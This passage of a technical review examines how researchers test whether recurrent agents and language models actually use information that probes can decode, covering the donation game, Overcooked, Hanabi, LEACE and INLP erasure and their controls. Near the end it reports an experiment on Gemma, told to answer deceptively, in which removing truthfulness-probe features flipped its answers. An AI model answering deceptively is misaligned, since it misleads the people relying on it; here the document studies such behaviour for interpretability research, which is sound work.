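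Two versions of Overcooked provide a check on the measures of teammate information. In the original, every agent sees the whole kitchen, while the second version hides information that a teammate may have. Private information flow exceeded its baseline in 20 per cent of the original layouts and 82 per cent of the new ones. For directed information, the figures were 40 per cent and 100 per cent. Tessera and colleagues take the difference in private information flow as validation, since their measure detected what the designers had changed. But part of the difference may come from how they counted, because they treated a property as present if any agent exceeded the baseline in any configuration, and the second version had four configurations per layout while the original had two.

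Memory did not significantly raise the return in any layout of either version. In one original layout, the recurrent agents scored 220 points less than the memoryless ones. Ignoring an unhelpful memory should not lower the return, so a deficit that large suggests that the recurrent agents were harder to train.

The Hanabi result is more surprising because players see everyone's cards but their own and must work out their hands from their teammates' clues. Yet recurrent agents beat memoryless agents by a median of only 0.279 points out of a maximum of 25, and the difference was not significant. Tessera and colleagues conclude that the two algorithms failed to make good use of recurrent memory. The agents' observations may also have reduced their need for memory. In the earlier *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) likewise found almost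 no benefit from memory in Hanabi. They noted that their agents could see the entire discard pile, which would remove the need to remember which cards had been discarded.

### How reliable the estimates are

History-action relevance is easy to calculate for Agent B because the agent's probabilities are known. For a trained network, researchers have to estimate it from samples of a hidden state that may contain 128 numbers. Tessera and colleagues use nearest-neighbour methods, which estimate dependence between variables from the distances between similar data points. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), such methods typically need large samples, and their estimates vary more as the number of conditioning variables grows. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that finite samples bias their estimates, so they use the shuffled baseline.

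Their own results show how serious the bias can be. A memoryless agent chooses from the current observation alone, so its true history-action relevance is 0. In Hanabi, however, the normalised estimates were 0.04 for memoryless agents and 0.05 for recurrent agents. In four of the five original Overcooked layouts, the memoryless agents had the higher estimate. The estimates represented the past with a window of recent observations for memoryless agents and with the hidden state for recurrent ones, but either method should give 0 for a memoryless agent.

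The shuffled baseline does not solve this problem. Shuffling an agent's actions breaks their connection with the current observation as well as with the past. The shuffled data therefore resemble an agent that ignores everything, but the right comparison is with an agent that ignores only its history. If the estimator does not fully control for the observation, a memoryless agent can score above this baseline. *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (2017) describes a better test, which shuffles values only among data points with similar conditioning variables. In the donation game, this would mean swapping actions only between rounds with the same observation.

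The finding that actions depend on history in all 37 scenarios is therefore less secure than the finding that memory raised returns in 16, which rests mainly on a direct comparison of scores. Tessera and colleagues also state that their measures capture statistical dependence rather than causation, although in their rule for directed information they call a score above the baseline "genuine causal influence". The more cautious description is right, because two teammates who respond to the same event at different speeds can produce a positive score without either responding to the other.

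### Scripted partners and shared rewards

One experiment in the 2025 study resembles the donation game more closely than most of the benchmarks do. Four agents earned a shared reward for predicting one another's actions. When all four learned together, even agents with no observations and no memory scored about 9, close to the 9.97 of ordinary recurrent agents, because the group settled on fixed habits. When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four with scripted agents, the recurrent agents' score fell to 4.80.

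They then trained new agents alongside two scripted partners whose actions followed repeating cycles, with a random starting point in each episode. Recurrent agents now did better than memoryless ones, and the estimated dependence of their actions on the hidden state rose. Unlike in the donation game, remembering a scripted partner was useful because the reward depended on predicting the partner's actions.

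All 37 scenarios in the later study are also cooperative, and none is a social dilemma. When teammates share a reward, an agent that withholds help from a teammate who has contributed little also lowers its own return. To divide the work better, an agent may remember what its teammate has done. Its actions would then depend on history even if it had no tendency to repay generosity or punish free-riding.

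## Why policies carry information they do not act on

Agent A stores its partner's record and ignores it by design. In a trained network, no designer sets the output weights for the record to zero, so the architecture or training must explain why the record is in memory and why it does not affect the agent's actions. Several causes are plausible, and more than one can operate in the same network. Researchers have measured some of them, mostly in networks that have no partners, while others are supported only by argument.

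### Directions in memory that the output ignores

Most of a large hidden state has no direct effect on the next action. Suppose a policy computes its log-odds of contributing with a linear layer:

L_t = u · h_t + b

Adding a vector δ to the hidden state changes L_t by u · δ. If that product is 0, the probability of contributing stays the same. When h has 128 entries, the vectors with u · δ = 0 form a 127-dimensional space, the null space of the readout. Even with six actions, the probabilities depend on only five score differences, which leaves at least 123 dimensions with no immediate effect. A probe can read a variable from any of these dimensions.

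A direction that the output ignores now can still matter later, because the network computes its next hidden state from the current one. A small change δ_t becomes roughly J_t δ_t one round later, where J_t is the matrix of derivatives of the next hidden state with respect to the current one. After k rounds, its effect on the log-odds is about

u · J_{t+k−1} … J_{t+1} J_t δ_t

To a first approximation, the stored variable is unused only if this product is 0 for every k, including k = 0, where it equals u · δ_t. If J never changed, checking k from 0 to 127 would be enough, because higher powers of a 128-by-128 matrix are linear combinations of the lower ones. In a real network, J depends on the hidden state and the next observation, so an experimenter has to edit the state and run the network forward.

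With the four-entry memory from the donation game, the delay can last three choices. If an agent's log-odds of contributing are −2 + 4y, where y is the oldest stored action, changing the newest entry from 0 to 1 does not affect its next three choices. By the fourth choice, that entry has become the oldest, and the edit raises the probability of contributing from 0.12 to 0.88. Agent A's entries also move down the list, but none of them ever affects the output.

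Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, found that trained networks can keep most of their activity in directions that have little direct effect on the output. They trained networks to produce a signal that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise. When the output weights started small, the two directions with the most activity reconstructed the output with an R² of 0.99. When the weights started large, the top two directions gave an R² of only 0.005, and it took eight to reach an R² above 0.9, although five held 90 per cent of the variance in activity. A variable that a probe finds in a network's strongest activity may therefore have little direct influence on the output. However, the measurement covers only direct influence, and strong activity could still drive the weaker directions through the recurrent connections.

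A variable can also affect the output scores without changing the chosen action. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a minimal example. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let a network score its two options 0 and Z − 2. The scores are (0, −2) when Z is 0 and (0, −1) when Z is 1. The second score determines Z exactly, but the network always chooses the first option, so seeing only the choice leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about Z.

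Whether this network uses Z depends on how it turns scores into actions. If the second option is to contribute, an agent that draws its action from the probabilities contributes 12 per cent of the time when Z is 0 and 27 per cent when Z is 1, so it uses Z. An agent that always takes the higher score never contributes, whatever the value of Z. Similarly, in the Llama model that preferred to defect in all 100 prompts, a social variable could change the scores without changing which option scores higher.

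Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested whether a real model loses information between its last hidden state and its scores. They gave the language model Pythia-1.4B prompts that paired six names with tasks, then asked for one name's task. They trained one decoder on the final hidden state and another on the scores of the candidate answers. On the 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the hidden-state decoder had no detectable advantage. The difference in log loss, a measure of prediction error, was −0.007 (95 per cent interval −0.179 to 0.162). With only 20 training examples per answer, the comparison could have missed a modest loss of information. It does show that a probe can be right where the model is wrong even when the output layer has not discarded the answer.

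### Memory that needs no training

Memory capacity measures the traces that past inputs leave in a recurrent network, whether or not the network has been trained. *Memory of recurrent networks* (2023) defines the capacity at a given lag as the share of variance in the input from that many steps ago that a linear readout can recover from the current state. *Photonic reservoir computing with dimensionally compressed readout* (2026) states that the total capacity over all lags cannot exceed the number of linearly independent variables in the state, and that a linear network can reach this limit.

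The table applies this measure to two untrained networks whose only input is a partner's action, decided each round by a fair coin flip. The first network is the single unit used earlier as a baseline for probes. It halves its value each round and adds 1 when the partner contributes. The second network has four units in a ring. Each unit passes half its value to the next, and the first unit also receives the partner's action.

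| Variable to recover | One unit | Four units in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's latest action | 0.75 | 0.996 |
| Action one round earlier | 0.19 | 0.996 |
| Action two rounds earlier | 0.05 | 0.996 |
| Action three rounds earlier | 0.01 | 0.996 |
| Total over all past rounds | 1 | 4 |
| Contribution record z | 0.66 | 0.996 |

Four untrained units are enough to recover z almost perfectly, so a hidden state with 128 entries has far more room than is needed to record z.

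Random weights do not usually form such a regular ring, and their memory may be short. *Scalable Online Recurrent Learning Using Columnar Neural Networks* (2021) examined two common recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU, at random initialisation. The gates that control how much of the old state is kept had values of about 0.5, so information decayed exponentially. At that rate, a trace would shrink to about a sixteenth of its original size after four rounds, which a probe can still magnify if there is little noise, and to about a millionth after 20 rounds.

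Other results suggest that untrained memory can last much longer. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze the recurrent weights of reinforcement learning agents at their random starting values and trained only the other layers. In one task, the agent saw a single bit, then a run of zeros, and earned a reward for reporting the bit at the end. Agents with frozen and trained GRUs both succeeded every time at delays of up to 128 steps. With a linear recurrent unit (LRU), the limit was 256 steps when frozen and 512 when trained. Across 18 harder settings, the frozen LRU agents earned an average of 0.464 and the trained ones 0.458, while frozen GRU agents earned 89 per cent as much as trained ones.

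Part of the discrepancy may come from the layers that Wang and colleagues did train. A trainable layer followed each frozen recurrent unit, and the final readout was nonlinear, so these layers could amplify a faint trace. Freezing the intermediate layers as well reduced the LRU agents' average from 0.464 to 0.392. A GRU's recurrent weights can also sustain a value that its gates alone would let decay. Either way, the agents acted on memories that training had not shaped, so random storage explains why a record is available but not why a policy fails to use it.

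The effect also occurs in networks that process images. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) probed such networks for facts about Atari games, such as the positions of objects. On a scale from 0 to 1, always guessing the most common value scored 0.14 and an untrained network scored 0.44. A network trained to reconstruct the screen scored 0.40, slightly worse than the untrained one.

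A researcher can test for this cause in a policy by applying the untrained baseline separately at each lag, comparing how accurately probes decode the partner's action from the trained network and from untrained copies. If accuracy declines with lag in the same way in both, training probably did not shape the memory. If accuracy in the trained network stays level for four rounds and then drops, training probably shaped what the network retains.

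### Traces that cost nothing to keep

Training by reward changes weights according to how they affect actions. If a piece of information in the network never affects the output, removing it would not change any action, so the reward creates no pressure to remove it. The information may still disappear as a side effect of learning other things, or because the training method shrinks all weights.

Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026), in *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, derive a result that makes this argument more precise. In their model, each independent part of a linear network has an input weight a, a recurrent weight b and an output weight c. An input from k steps ago therefore reaches the output with weight c·bᵏ·a. The training error contains a penalty

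½ c²a² Σᵢⱼ b^(T−i) Cᵢⱼ b^(T−j)

where T is the length of the sequence and Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the inputs at steps i and j. With uncorrelated or positively correlated inputs, more memory (a larger positive b) means a larger penalty, so training cuts back memory that the task does not need. But the whole penalty is multiplied by c². Where the output weight is 0, memory is free. Fokam and colleagues trained their networks on known target values rather than rewards, so the result carries over to policies only by analogy.

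The best measurement, which also comes from networks trained on known answers, only partly supports the argument. In *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024) trained recurrent networks to judge whether an object matched another shown one, two or three steps earlier. The networks compared the objects' location, identity or category, and decoders could read all three almost perfectly from the image features the networks received. Networks trained on only one of these properties generally did not preserve the other two well in their hidden state. When a network had trained on all three, decoders read the properties irrelevant to the current task with more than 85 per cent accuracy.

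The single-property networks show that training can remove useless information. The broadly trained networks kept information that was useless for the current task but had been useful in others. A policy trained only on the donation game with scripted partners might therefore lose the record, while one trained on many games might still encode it in games where it has no value. A probe could thus find a social variable almost anywhere in a broadly trained agent.

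A direct test would be to train an agent with responsive partners until it reciprocates, then continue training it with scripted ones. If unused traces persist because training does not penalize them, the agent should stop responding to the record while a probe can still decode it. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind with a social variable.

### A value estimate with different needs

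Many reinforcement learning algorithms train an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate helps train the actor but plays no part in choosing actions after training. The two often share most of a network, so the shared layers can contain information learned for the critic that the actor never uses.

The donation game gives a clean example. Suppose half the partners contribute 90 per cent of the time and half contribute 10 per cent of the time, and none of them responds to the agent. The best action is never to contribute, whatever the record. But ten more rounds bring an average of 27 units from a generous partner and only 3 from a stingy one, so the critic needs the record to make a good estimate. Training the critic will push the shared network to store z, and the actor has no use for it. (If every partner flipped a fair coin,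 past contributions would not predict future ones, and the critic would not need z either.)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when the critic's training signal dominates, shared features can become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) used the algorithm PPO to train agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with many generated levels. In some agents the actor and critic shared a network, and in others each had its own. The separate critic's features had 35 per cent more information about which level the agent was playing than the shared network's features did, and the separate actor's features had 20 per cent less. A level stays fixed throughout an episode, much as a partner's character does in the donation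 game, so a critic that stores the level is a reasonable analogue of one that stores who the partner is.

When the actor and critic had separate networks, information about future reward (value) rose by 41 per cent in the critic and by 37 per cent in the actor. Garcin and colleagues attribute the actor's increase to the data it collected. The critic's estimates steered the policy towards situations whose observations contained more information about value, while the share of that information the actor extracted did not change significantly. Giving the critic its own network may therefore not remove value information from the actor.

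None of these agents had partners, and most of the analysis concerns features computed from images. To check for this cause in a social policy, a researcher could train matched agents that differ only in whether the critic's errors adjust the shared layers, and then probe both for the record. The researcher could also compare the two output layers by changing the hidden state along the direction that encodes z. If this changes the value estimate but never the action probabilities, even several rounds later, then z is in memory only for the critic.

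### Information that is available elsewhere

An agent has no need to remember a fact that it can see. Fokam and colleagues proved when memory is worth learning in their linear model. Starting from small weights, the network develops positive memory only if

s_(T−1) / s_T > C_(T−1,T) / C_(T,T)

The left side is how strongly the target depends on the previous input relative to the current one. The right side is the correlation between the two inputs, which reflects how well the current input already predicts the previous one. The condition requires the left side to be larger.

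Suppose a partner repeats its last move 80 per cent of the time, so successive moves have a correlation of 0.6. An agent needs only the latest move to predict the next one. The next move has a correlation of 0.6 with the latest move and 0.36 with the one before, so the ratio is 0.6, exactly on the boundary. Fokam and colleagues simulated a case with these proportions, and their network built up a little memory early in training and then lost all of it. They also found the predicted threshold in 19 real data series, including weather, finance and brain recordings.

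A probe would still predict z fairly well from such a network's hidden state, because the hidden state contains the partner's latest move, which alone predicts z with an R² of 0.50. The network would appear to store the record even though the probe was using only the latest move.

The agent's own moves can produce the same illusion. A tit-for-tat agent copies its partner's previous move, so its own last four moves match its partner's moves from one round earlier. If its hidden state keeps a trace of its own moves, a probe can decode most of the partner's record from that trace. Yet the agent chooses from the current observation alone, so editing the trace would not change its choices.

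A simple test is to replace the agent's actions with random ones for a few rounds, which breaks the link between its moves and its partner's. If the probe's predictions then follow the agent's moves, the probe had been decoding those moves rather than the partner's. Theory supports this cause for policies trained by reward, but there is little direct evidence for it. Tessera and colleagues found that memory did not help in kitchens where agents could see everything, which is consistent with this cause, but they did not edit the agents' memories.

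### Partners that never vary or never respond

Even a record that the agent cannot see elsewhere is worth acting on only if the best action depends on it. The most that an agent can gain from knowing z is

E[max_a Q(z, a)] − max_a E[Q(z, a)]

where Q(z, a) is the average future reward for action a given record z, and E averages over the records the agent meets. The first term lets the agent choose a different action for each record, and the second makes it choose one action for all of them. If the same action is best for every z, the two terms are equal and the record is worthless to the actor.

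The donation game shows why partners must both vary and respond. In the table, some partners play tit-for-tat, starting with a contribution, and the others never contribute. The figures are average payoffs per round, excluding the opening rounds in which the agent learns which type of partner it has.

| Training partners | Always contribute | Never contribute | Contribute only to contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
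| All play tit-for-tat | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| None ever contributes | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of each | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

A fixed action does as well as conditioning on the record when there is only one kind of partner, but conditioning earns twice as much as the best fixed action when there are both kinds. Variety alone would not be enough, because if partners were generous or stingy but never responded, never contributing would be the best policy against all of them.

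Weis and colleagues found that agents trained with varied co-players learn a policy that finds a good response during the episode. This adaptability makes the agents open to extortion, because a co-player can steer how they adapt to its own advantage. When agents exert this pressure on each other, they learn to cooperate. These results support one half of the argument, that agents learn to respond to co-players when doing so increases their reward.

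Only an argument supports the other half, that agents with uniform or unresponsive partners store a record and leave it unused. The closest evidence comes from Mon-Williams and colleagues' single-partner agents. A probe could decode partner speed from their memory, but nobody has tested whether they acted on it. One test would be to freeze the recurrent weights of an agent trained with scripted partners, as Wang and colleagues did with random weights, and retrain only its output layer with a mixture of responsive partners. If the agent quickly learned to reciprocate, its memory had already been adequate and only the incentive was missing.

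### Learning that never connects memory to action

An agent sometimes performs badly even when acting on a stored variable would increase its reward. Allchin designed a set of tasks to separate this failure from a failure of memory. In each task, the agent steers a finite automaton whose state is hidden and can change whenever the automaton receives a symbol. At each step, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the symbol, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol. The reward is 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

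Because the whole machine is known, Allchin could calculate the best possible play. Let V(q, r) be the chance of success from state q with r steps left, and let q′ be the state that follows after symbol a. Then V(q, 0) is 1 for accepting states and 0 for others, and

V(q, r) = ½ max_a V(q′, r−1) + ½ mean_a V(q′, r−1)

Allchin calculated the highest achievable success rate by working backwards from the last step, then divided each agent's success rate by it, so a reward of 1 means optimal play. The probe gap is the accuracy of a linear probe for the machine's state minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. To check the architecture, Allchin also trained GRU networks directly on the correct states, and the networks learned to track those states almost perfectly.

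These measurements separate two kinds of failure. In a perception gap, the network could represent the state, but reward training does not teach it to. On an automaton that validates the checksum in product barcodes, the agent's reward fell 0.82 short of optimal and its probe gap was only +0.03. In a planning gap, the state is decodable but the agent plays poorly. On a task in which the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe gap was +0.62 and the reward was only 0.41. Reward alone was not enough to distinguish the two, since probe gaps ranged from 0.03 to 0.65 among nine tasks with clearly suboptimal play.

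Allchin then trained agents on 153 randomly generated automata and found 106 perception gaps, 21 planning gaps and 26 successes. The number of planning gaps grew from 15 to 31 as the reward required for good play rose from 0.80 to 0.90. Perception gaps were especially common in automata where no symbol merges two states, which accounted for 86 of the 106.

Allchin proposes that this pattern arises from the difficulty of credit assignment, or working out which earlier action led to a reward. In these automata, an early action permanently affects the state, but later random symbols make its effect on the outcome unpredictable. If the task is to finish with an even number of 1s, a single random symbol gives the agent a 50% chance of success whatever it did before. For an agent that has not yet learned to respond to later symbols, the learning signal from an action ten steps before the end is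 at most about a thousandth of its full strength. A contribution that a partner repays only after many noisy rounds could pose a similar problem. The analysis explains why an agent might never learn to store a variable, but not the planning gaps, whose cause remains unknown.

An agent can have a planning gap and still use the state. Allchin edited the hidden states of five agents that had a planning gap on a task in which the sequence had to end in 101. Three of them responded more to the decoded edit than to random ones. In the most responsive agent, the preferred action changed as the edit implied in 47% of cases. Allchin made the same edits in seven policies that had received extra training to predict the machine's state, and the action changed as predicted in 32% to 68% of cases. The most responsive planning-gap agent was therefore within the range of policies that clearly used the state,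 even though it played badly.

The two agents that responded no more to the decoded edit than to random edits may not be clear cases of non-use either, because Allchin's test counts only changes in the preferred action. An edit can more than double an action's probability without making it the preferred action, as in the two-score example.

An agent can play poorly for many reasons besides ignoring what is in its memory. If Agent B's rule were reversed, so that its log-odds of contributing were 2 − 4z, the agent would use the record exactly as much as B does. But it would contribute 88 per cent of the time to a partner who has given nothing and 12 per cent of the time to one who has always given. It would earn very little with a mixture of tit-for-tat players and free-riders, and an observer who saw only its low reward and a successful probe might wrongly conclude that it was not using the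 record.

Allchin's experiments with a language model show that a model can play badly while its state remains decodable, and play well when the state is much less decodable. Allchin used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B to steer a seven-state counter, and in several runs its play became nearly optimal and then collapsed. After one collapse it earned 0.06 of the best possible reward, less than random play, but a probe still identified the state with 78 per cent accuracy, where chance was 14 to 20 per cent. In another run, two checkpoints only 15 training steps apart both played well, but probe accuracy was 100 per cent in one and 46 per cent in the other. The state was already decodable with 87 per cent accuracy before this training began, so the probe's accuracy after the collapse is little evidence about whether reward teaches a model to store the state.

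When the best policy is known, as it is for these automata, a researcher can test for a missing connection between memory and action by freezing the recurrent weights and training a new output layer to choose the best action from the hidden state. If the agent plays well with the new layer, the hidden state already contained the information needed to play well in a form the policy could have used, and the original training failed to connect it to the action. If the agent still plays badly, the hidden state probably lacks something else the agent needs, or holds it in a form the output layer cannot read.

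## Removing the variable from the hidden state

Training a new output layer shows what a policy could have done with its memory. To find out whether the original policy depends on a variable stored there, a researcher can remove the variable, let the agent choose, and compare its choices with those it makes when its memory is intact. *Amnesic Probing* introduced this test, using the language model BERT. It is hard to remove all of the variable without removing other information too.

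### From single units to linear erasure

The crudest method, ablation, sets some of the network's units to zero. *How Do You Act?* (2020) applied it to an agent trained to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart. The ablated agent still accelerated the pole upwards but never stabilised it. The activations suggested that single units matter only as part of larger groups, so zeroing units one at a time can miss a variable that many of them encode together.

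The record is easier to ablate in the three invented agents from the donation game because each agent stores it in four dedicated entries of the hidden state. The table shows the probability of contributing after two kinds of ablation.

| Edit to the four entries | Agent A | B and C, empty record | B and C, full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Set to 0 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
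| Set to the average, 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Agent A is unaffected, as expected. Setting the entries to zero makes Agent B treat every partner as a free-rider, because zero is a meaningful value of the record. Replacing each entry with its average is closer to removing the information, and it makes B's response 0.5 for every partner. Agent C responds in the same way because the entries a probe uses to decode z are C's record of the units it received.

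In most trained networks, a variable is spread over many units, so researchers remove a direction instead. Let w be the weights of a linear probe for z and h̄ the average hidden state. Projecting out the probe's direction gives

h′ = h − [w · (h − h̄) / (w · w)] w

The formula moves every hidden state along w until the probe's prediction is the same for all of them. In Agent B, the probe's weight on each of the four entries is 0.25, so the formula subtracts z − 0.5 from each entry. A record of 1, 0, 0, 0 becomes 1.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25. For every record, the four entries now add up to 2 and B's log-odds are 0.

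Projection guarantees only that this probe fails. Suppose a fifth entry holds the partner's total contributions over the whole episode. The original probe gives it no weight, because the other four entries already determine z, so the projection does not change it. A new probe can then use the total to predict z. *Amnesic Probing* addressed this problem with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a classifier, projects out its directions, trains another on what remains, and continues until no classifier does better than guessing the most common answer. To remove the grammatical relations between words, INLP had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

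*LEACE* (2023) replaces this loop with a single formula for least-squares concept erasure (LEACE):

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − h̄)

Here W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P projects onto the directions that covary with z, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. When z is a single number, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h − s (ẑ − z̄) / Var(ẑ)

where ẑ is the best linear prediction of z from the hidden state and s lists the covariance of each unit with z. LEACE therefore subtracts from every unit the part of its activity that a linear regression on ẑ would predict. Afterwards no unit has any covariance with z, and no linear probe can beat a constant prediction. (For a numerical variable such as z, this holds when squared error is the measure.) Among all linear edits that achieve this, including those that add a constant, LEACE changes the activations least on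 average. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a concept's direction is identical to LEACE when the activations are uncorrelated, have equal variance and average zero. The two methods also agree on the four-entry record, because its entries are interchangeable.

LEACE does not remove non-linear traces. The next table shows what is left of Agent B's record after erasure.

| Original z | The four entries after erasure, in some order |
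|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

A linear probe can't recover z here, but the largest entry alone distinguishes every value of z except 0 and 1. Agent B sums the entries, so these traces of z don't affect it. A trained policy's non-linear update f could rebuild part of the record from them.

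Anything that knows the partner's latest action x can also recover z from the erased record. The newest entry is now x − z + 0.5, so subtracting it from x + 0.5 gives z exactly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly distinguishes guarding a variable across all the data from guarding it within each group of cases that share a task label. *LEACE* conjectures that no small edit can stop every non-linear decoder from recovering a variable unless the experimenter knows in detail how the data were generated. A policy that behaves normally after linear erasure may therefore still be using the variable.

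### Measuring the effect of erasure

The obvious measures are the changes in the agent's action probabilities, in how its contributions depend on the partner's record, and in its return. These can give different results. Against partners who flip a fair coin, erasure leaves Agent B's average rate of contributing and its return unchanged, but its contributions no longer depend on the partner's record. The reciprocity slope, which is the change in the probability of contributing when the partner's record goes from empty to full, falls from 0.76 to 0.

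Erasing the record does lower B's return when the record is useful. If half the partners play tit-for-tat and half never contribute, B's average return over a long episode falls from 0.44 to 0.25 per round, because B then gives to free-riders half the time. An experimenter who measured only return against coin-flipping partners would have concluded that B never used its record.

Almost any damage to a network changes its behaviour somewhat, so the effect of erasing a record must be compared with that of a random edit of equal size. Erasing a full record moves four entries of B's hidden state by 0.5 each, a change of length 1, and shifts the log-odds by 2. If the hidden state has 128 entries and the other 124 don't affect B's output, a random change of length 1 typically shifts the log-odds by only about 0.18.

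The random control exposed a serious problem with INLP. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the original experiments on BERT. The table gives the percentage of words the model predicted correctly after each edit. The intact model predicted 94.1 per cent correctly.

| Property removed | INLP | Equally many random directions | LEACE | Equally many random directions |
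|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For the first two properties, INLP removed more than 760 directions and did less damage than removing the same number at random, so its enormous effect is no evidence of whether the model uses the property. LEACE removed 41 and 45 directions for the same properties, and its effects were much smaller than INLP's but clearly larger than those of its controls. The choice of erasure method can also change the layer at which a variable seems to matter most. *LEACE* compared the two methods on part of speech in BERT and found that INLP had its greatest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

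These controls match the number of directions removed, but not necessarily the size of the edit. A random direction may carry little of the network's activity, in which case removing it barely changes the hidden state. It is safer to match the average distance that the edit moves the state.

Removing a decodable property did not always make BERT worse at predicting words. In the original study, a probe detected the starts of phrases with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the same answer. Removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2 per cent, slightly above the intact model's 94.0. As far as linear erasure can show, phrase boundaries in BERT's final layer are decodable but unused, like the partner's record in Agent A.

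### Damage to other variables

Even a precise eraser can change variables that correlate with its target, and a random control will not detect this. For example, an agent might ignore its partner and count rounds. One of its units is 0 in the first half of the episode and 1 in the second. The agent's log-odds of contributing are −1 + 2c, where c is that unit's value, so it contributes 27 per cent of the time in the first half and 73 per cent in the second. Its partners happen to contribute 25 per cent of the time in the first half and 75 per cent in the second.

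The counter now covaries with z, so LEACE edits it too. Apart from the few rounds around the switch, the counter's new value in the second half is about 1 − 1.14(z − 0.5). The agent now contributes 46 per cent of the time to a partner with a full record and 90 per cent of the time to one with an empty record. Erasing z has made an indifferent agent respond to z, in the opposite direction from a reciprocator. Projecting out a probe that reads only the four record entries would have left the counter unchanged. However, simple projection can miss copies of a variable that LEACE would remove, so neither method is always better. In a simulated game, the experimenter can avoid the problem by using partners whose generosity is independent of the round number.

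As a second control for this kind of damage, *Amnesic Probing* erased a property, supplied its correct labels as extra inputs, and retrained the final part of the network. If performance recovers, the missing property is enough to account for the loss. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' version, accuracy returned to about 97 per cent after LEACE for all three properties, but only to 87 per cent after INLP had removed grammatical relations. Recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because retraining can teach a network to use labels it previously ignored. For phrase beginnings, which BERT did not seem to need, accuracy with the labels rose to 97 per cent, higher than the intact model's.

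Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed scoring the edit itself before looking at its effect on behaviour. Completeness is how fully the edit changes the target variable, and selectivity is how little it changes others. New probes, trained on separate data in which the variables are independent, supply both scores. For the removal of a variable with k possible values,

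completeness = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] δ

where δ is the distance between the probe's predicted probabilities and an even split among the values. Selectivity falls from 1 towards 0 as the probes' predictions for the other variables shift. Canby and colleagues combine the two into a reliability score using the harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

One study tested BERT on choosing singular or plural verbs. In BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, and another linear removal method scored 0.30 and 0.78. A method that used the same kind of classifiers as INLP, but swapped singular and plural instead of removing the distinction, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

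The completeness scores could be low even if the edit removed the information. If a probe assigns a 95 per cent probability to "singular" for every edited state, its output no longer distinguishes singular from plural subjects, but completeness is only 0.1 because that output is far from 50–50. Canby and colleagues suspect a similar mismatch. Every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so an erased activation corresponds to no real input and is unlike anything the probes were trained on. The same problem arises in the donation game when the experimenter sets Agent B's entries to zero. This removes all information about the actual partner, yet a probe classifies every partner as a free-rider. Replacing one real value with another avoids this problem.

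### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

A probe's direction can mix components that drive behaviour with components that only help the probe. Tiwari and colleagues separated them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. A probe with weights w gives a score of about Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ), so w · dᵢ measures how closely feature i aligns with the probe. Removing a set of features means subtracting their terms from h and running the rest of the model on the result.

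Tiwari and colleagues found that projecting out the whole direction of their truthfulness probe flipped 18 per cent of Gemma's true-or-false answers. Removing sixteen features that ranked high in both alignment with the probe and the model's sensitivity to them flipped 12 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the sixteen most aligned with the probe and about 1 per cent for sixteen random ones. The model used the direction that the probe had found, but the features with the most weight in that direction did not have the largest effect on the answers.

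This is partly because alignment ignores how active a feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose sixteen features by their contribution to the probe's score, removing them flipped nearly 18 per cent of answers. The size of the edit doesn't explain the differences, because the shared set had a larger effect than the sixteen most aligned features but accounted for less of the activation vector's length (5.7 per cent, compared with 13.9 per cent).

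Removing more features did not always have more effect. The share of flipped answers rose to 31 per cent with 96 shared features removed, then fell to 10 per cent with all 126 removed, because the last features pushed the answer the other way. A single large ablation can therefore hide a variable's influence. Eighty-six answers flipped from true to false and only 4 from false to true. The model had been told to answer deceptively, and removing the features did not make it more accurate. An edit can show that a component controls an output without showing that the component represents honesty. These results come from one layer of one language model.

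### Records that come back

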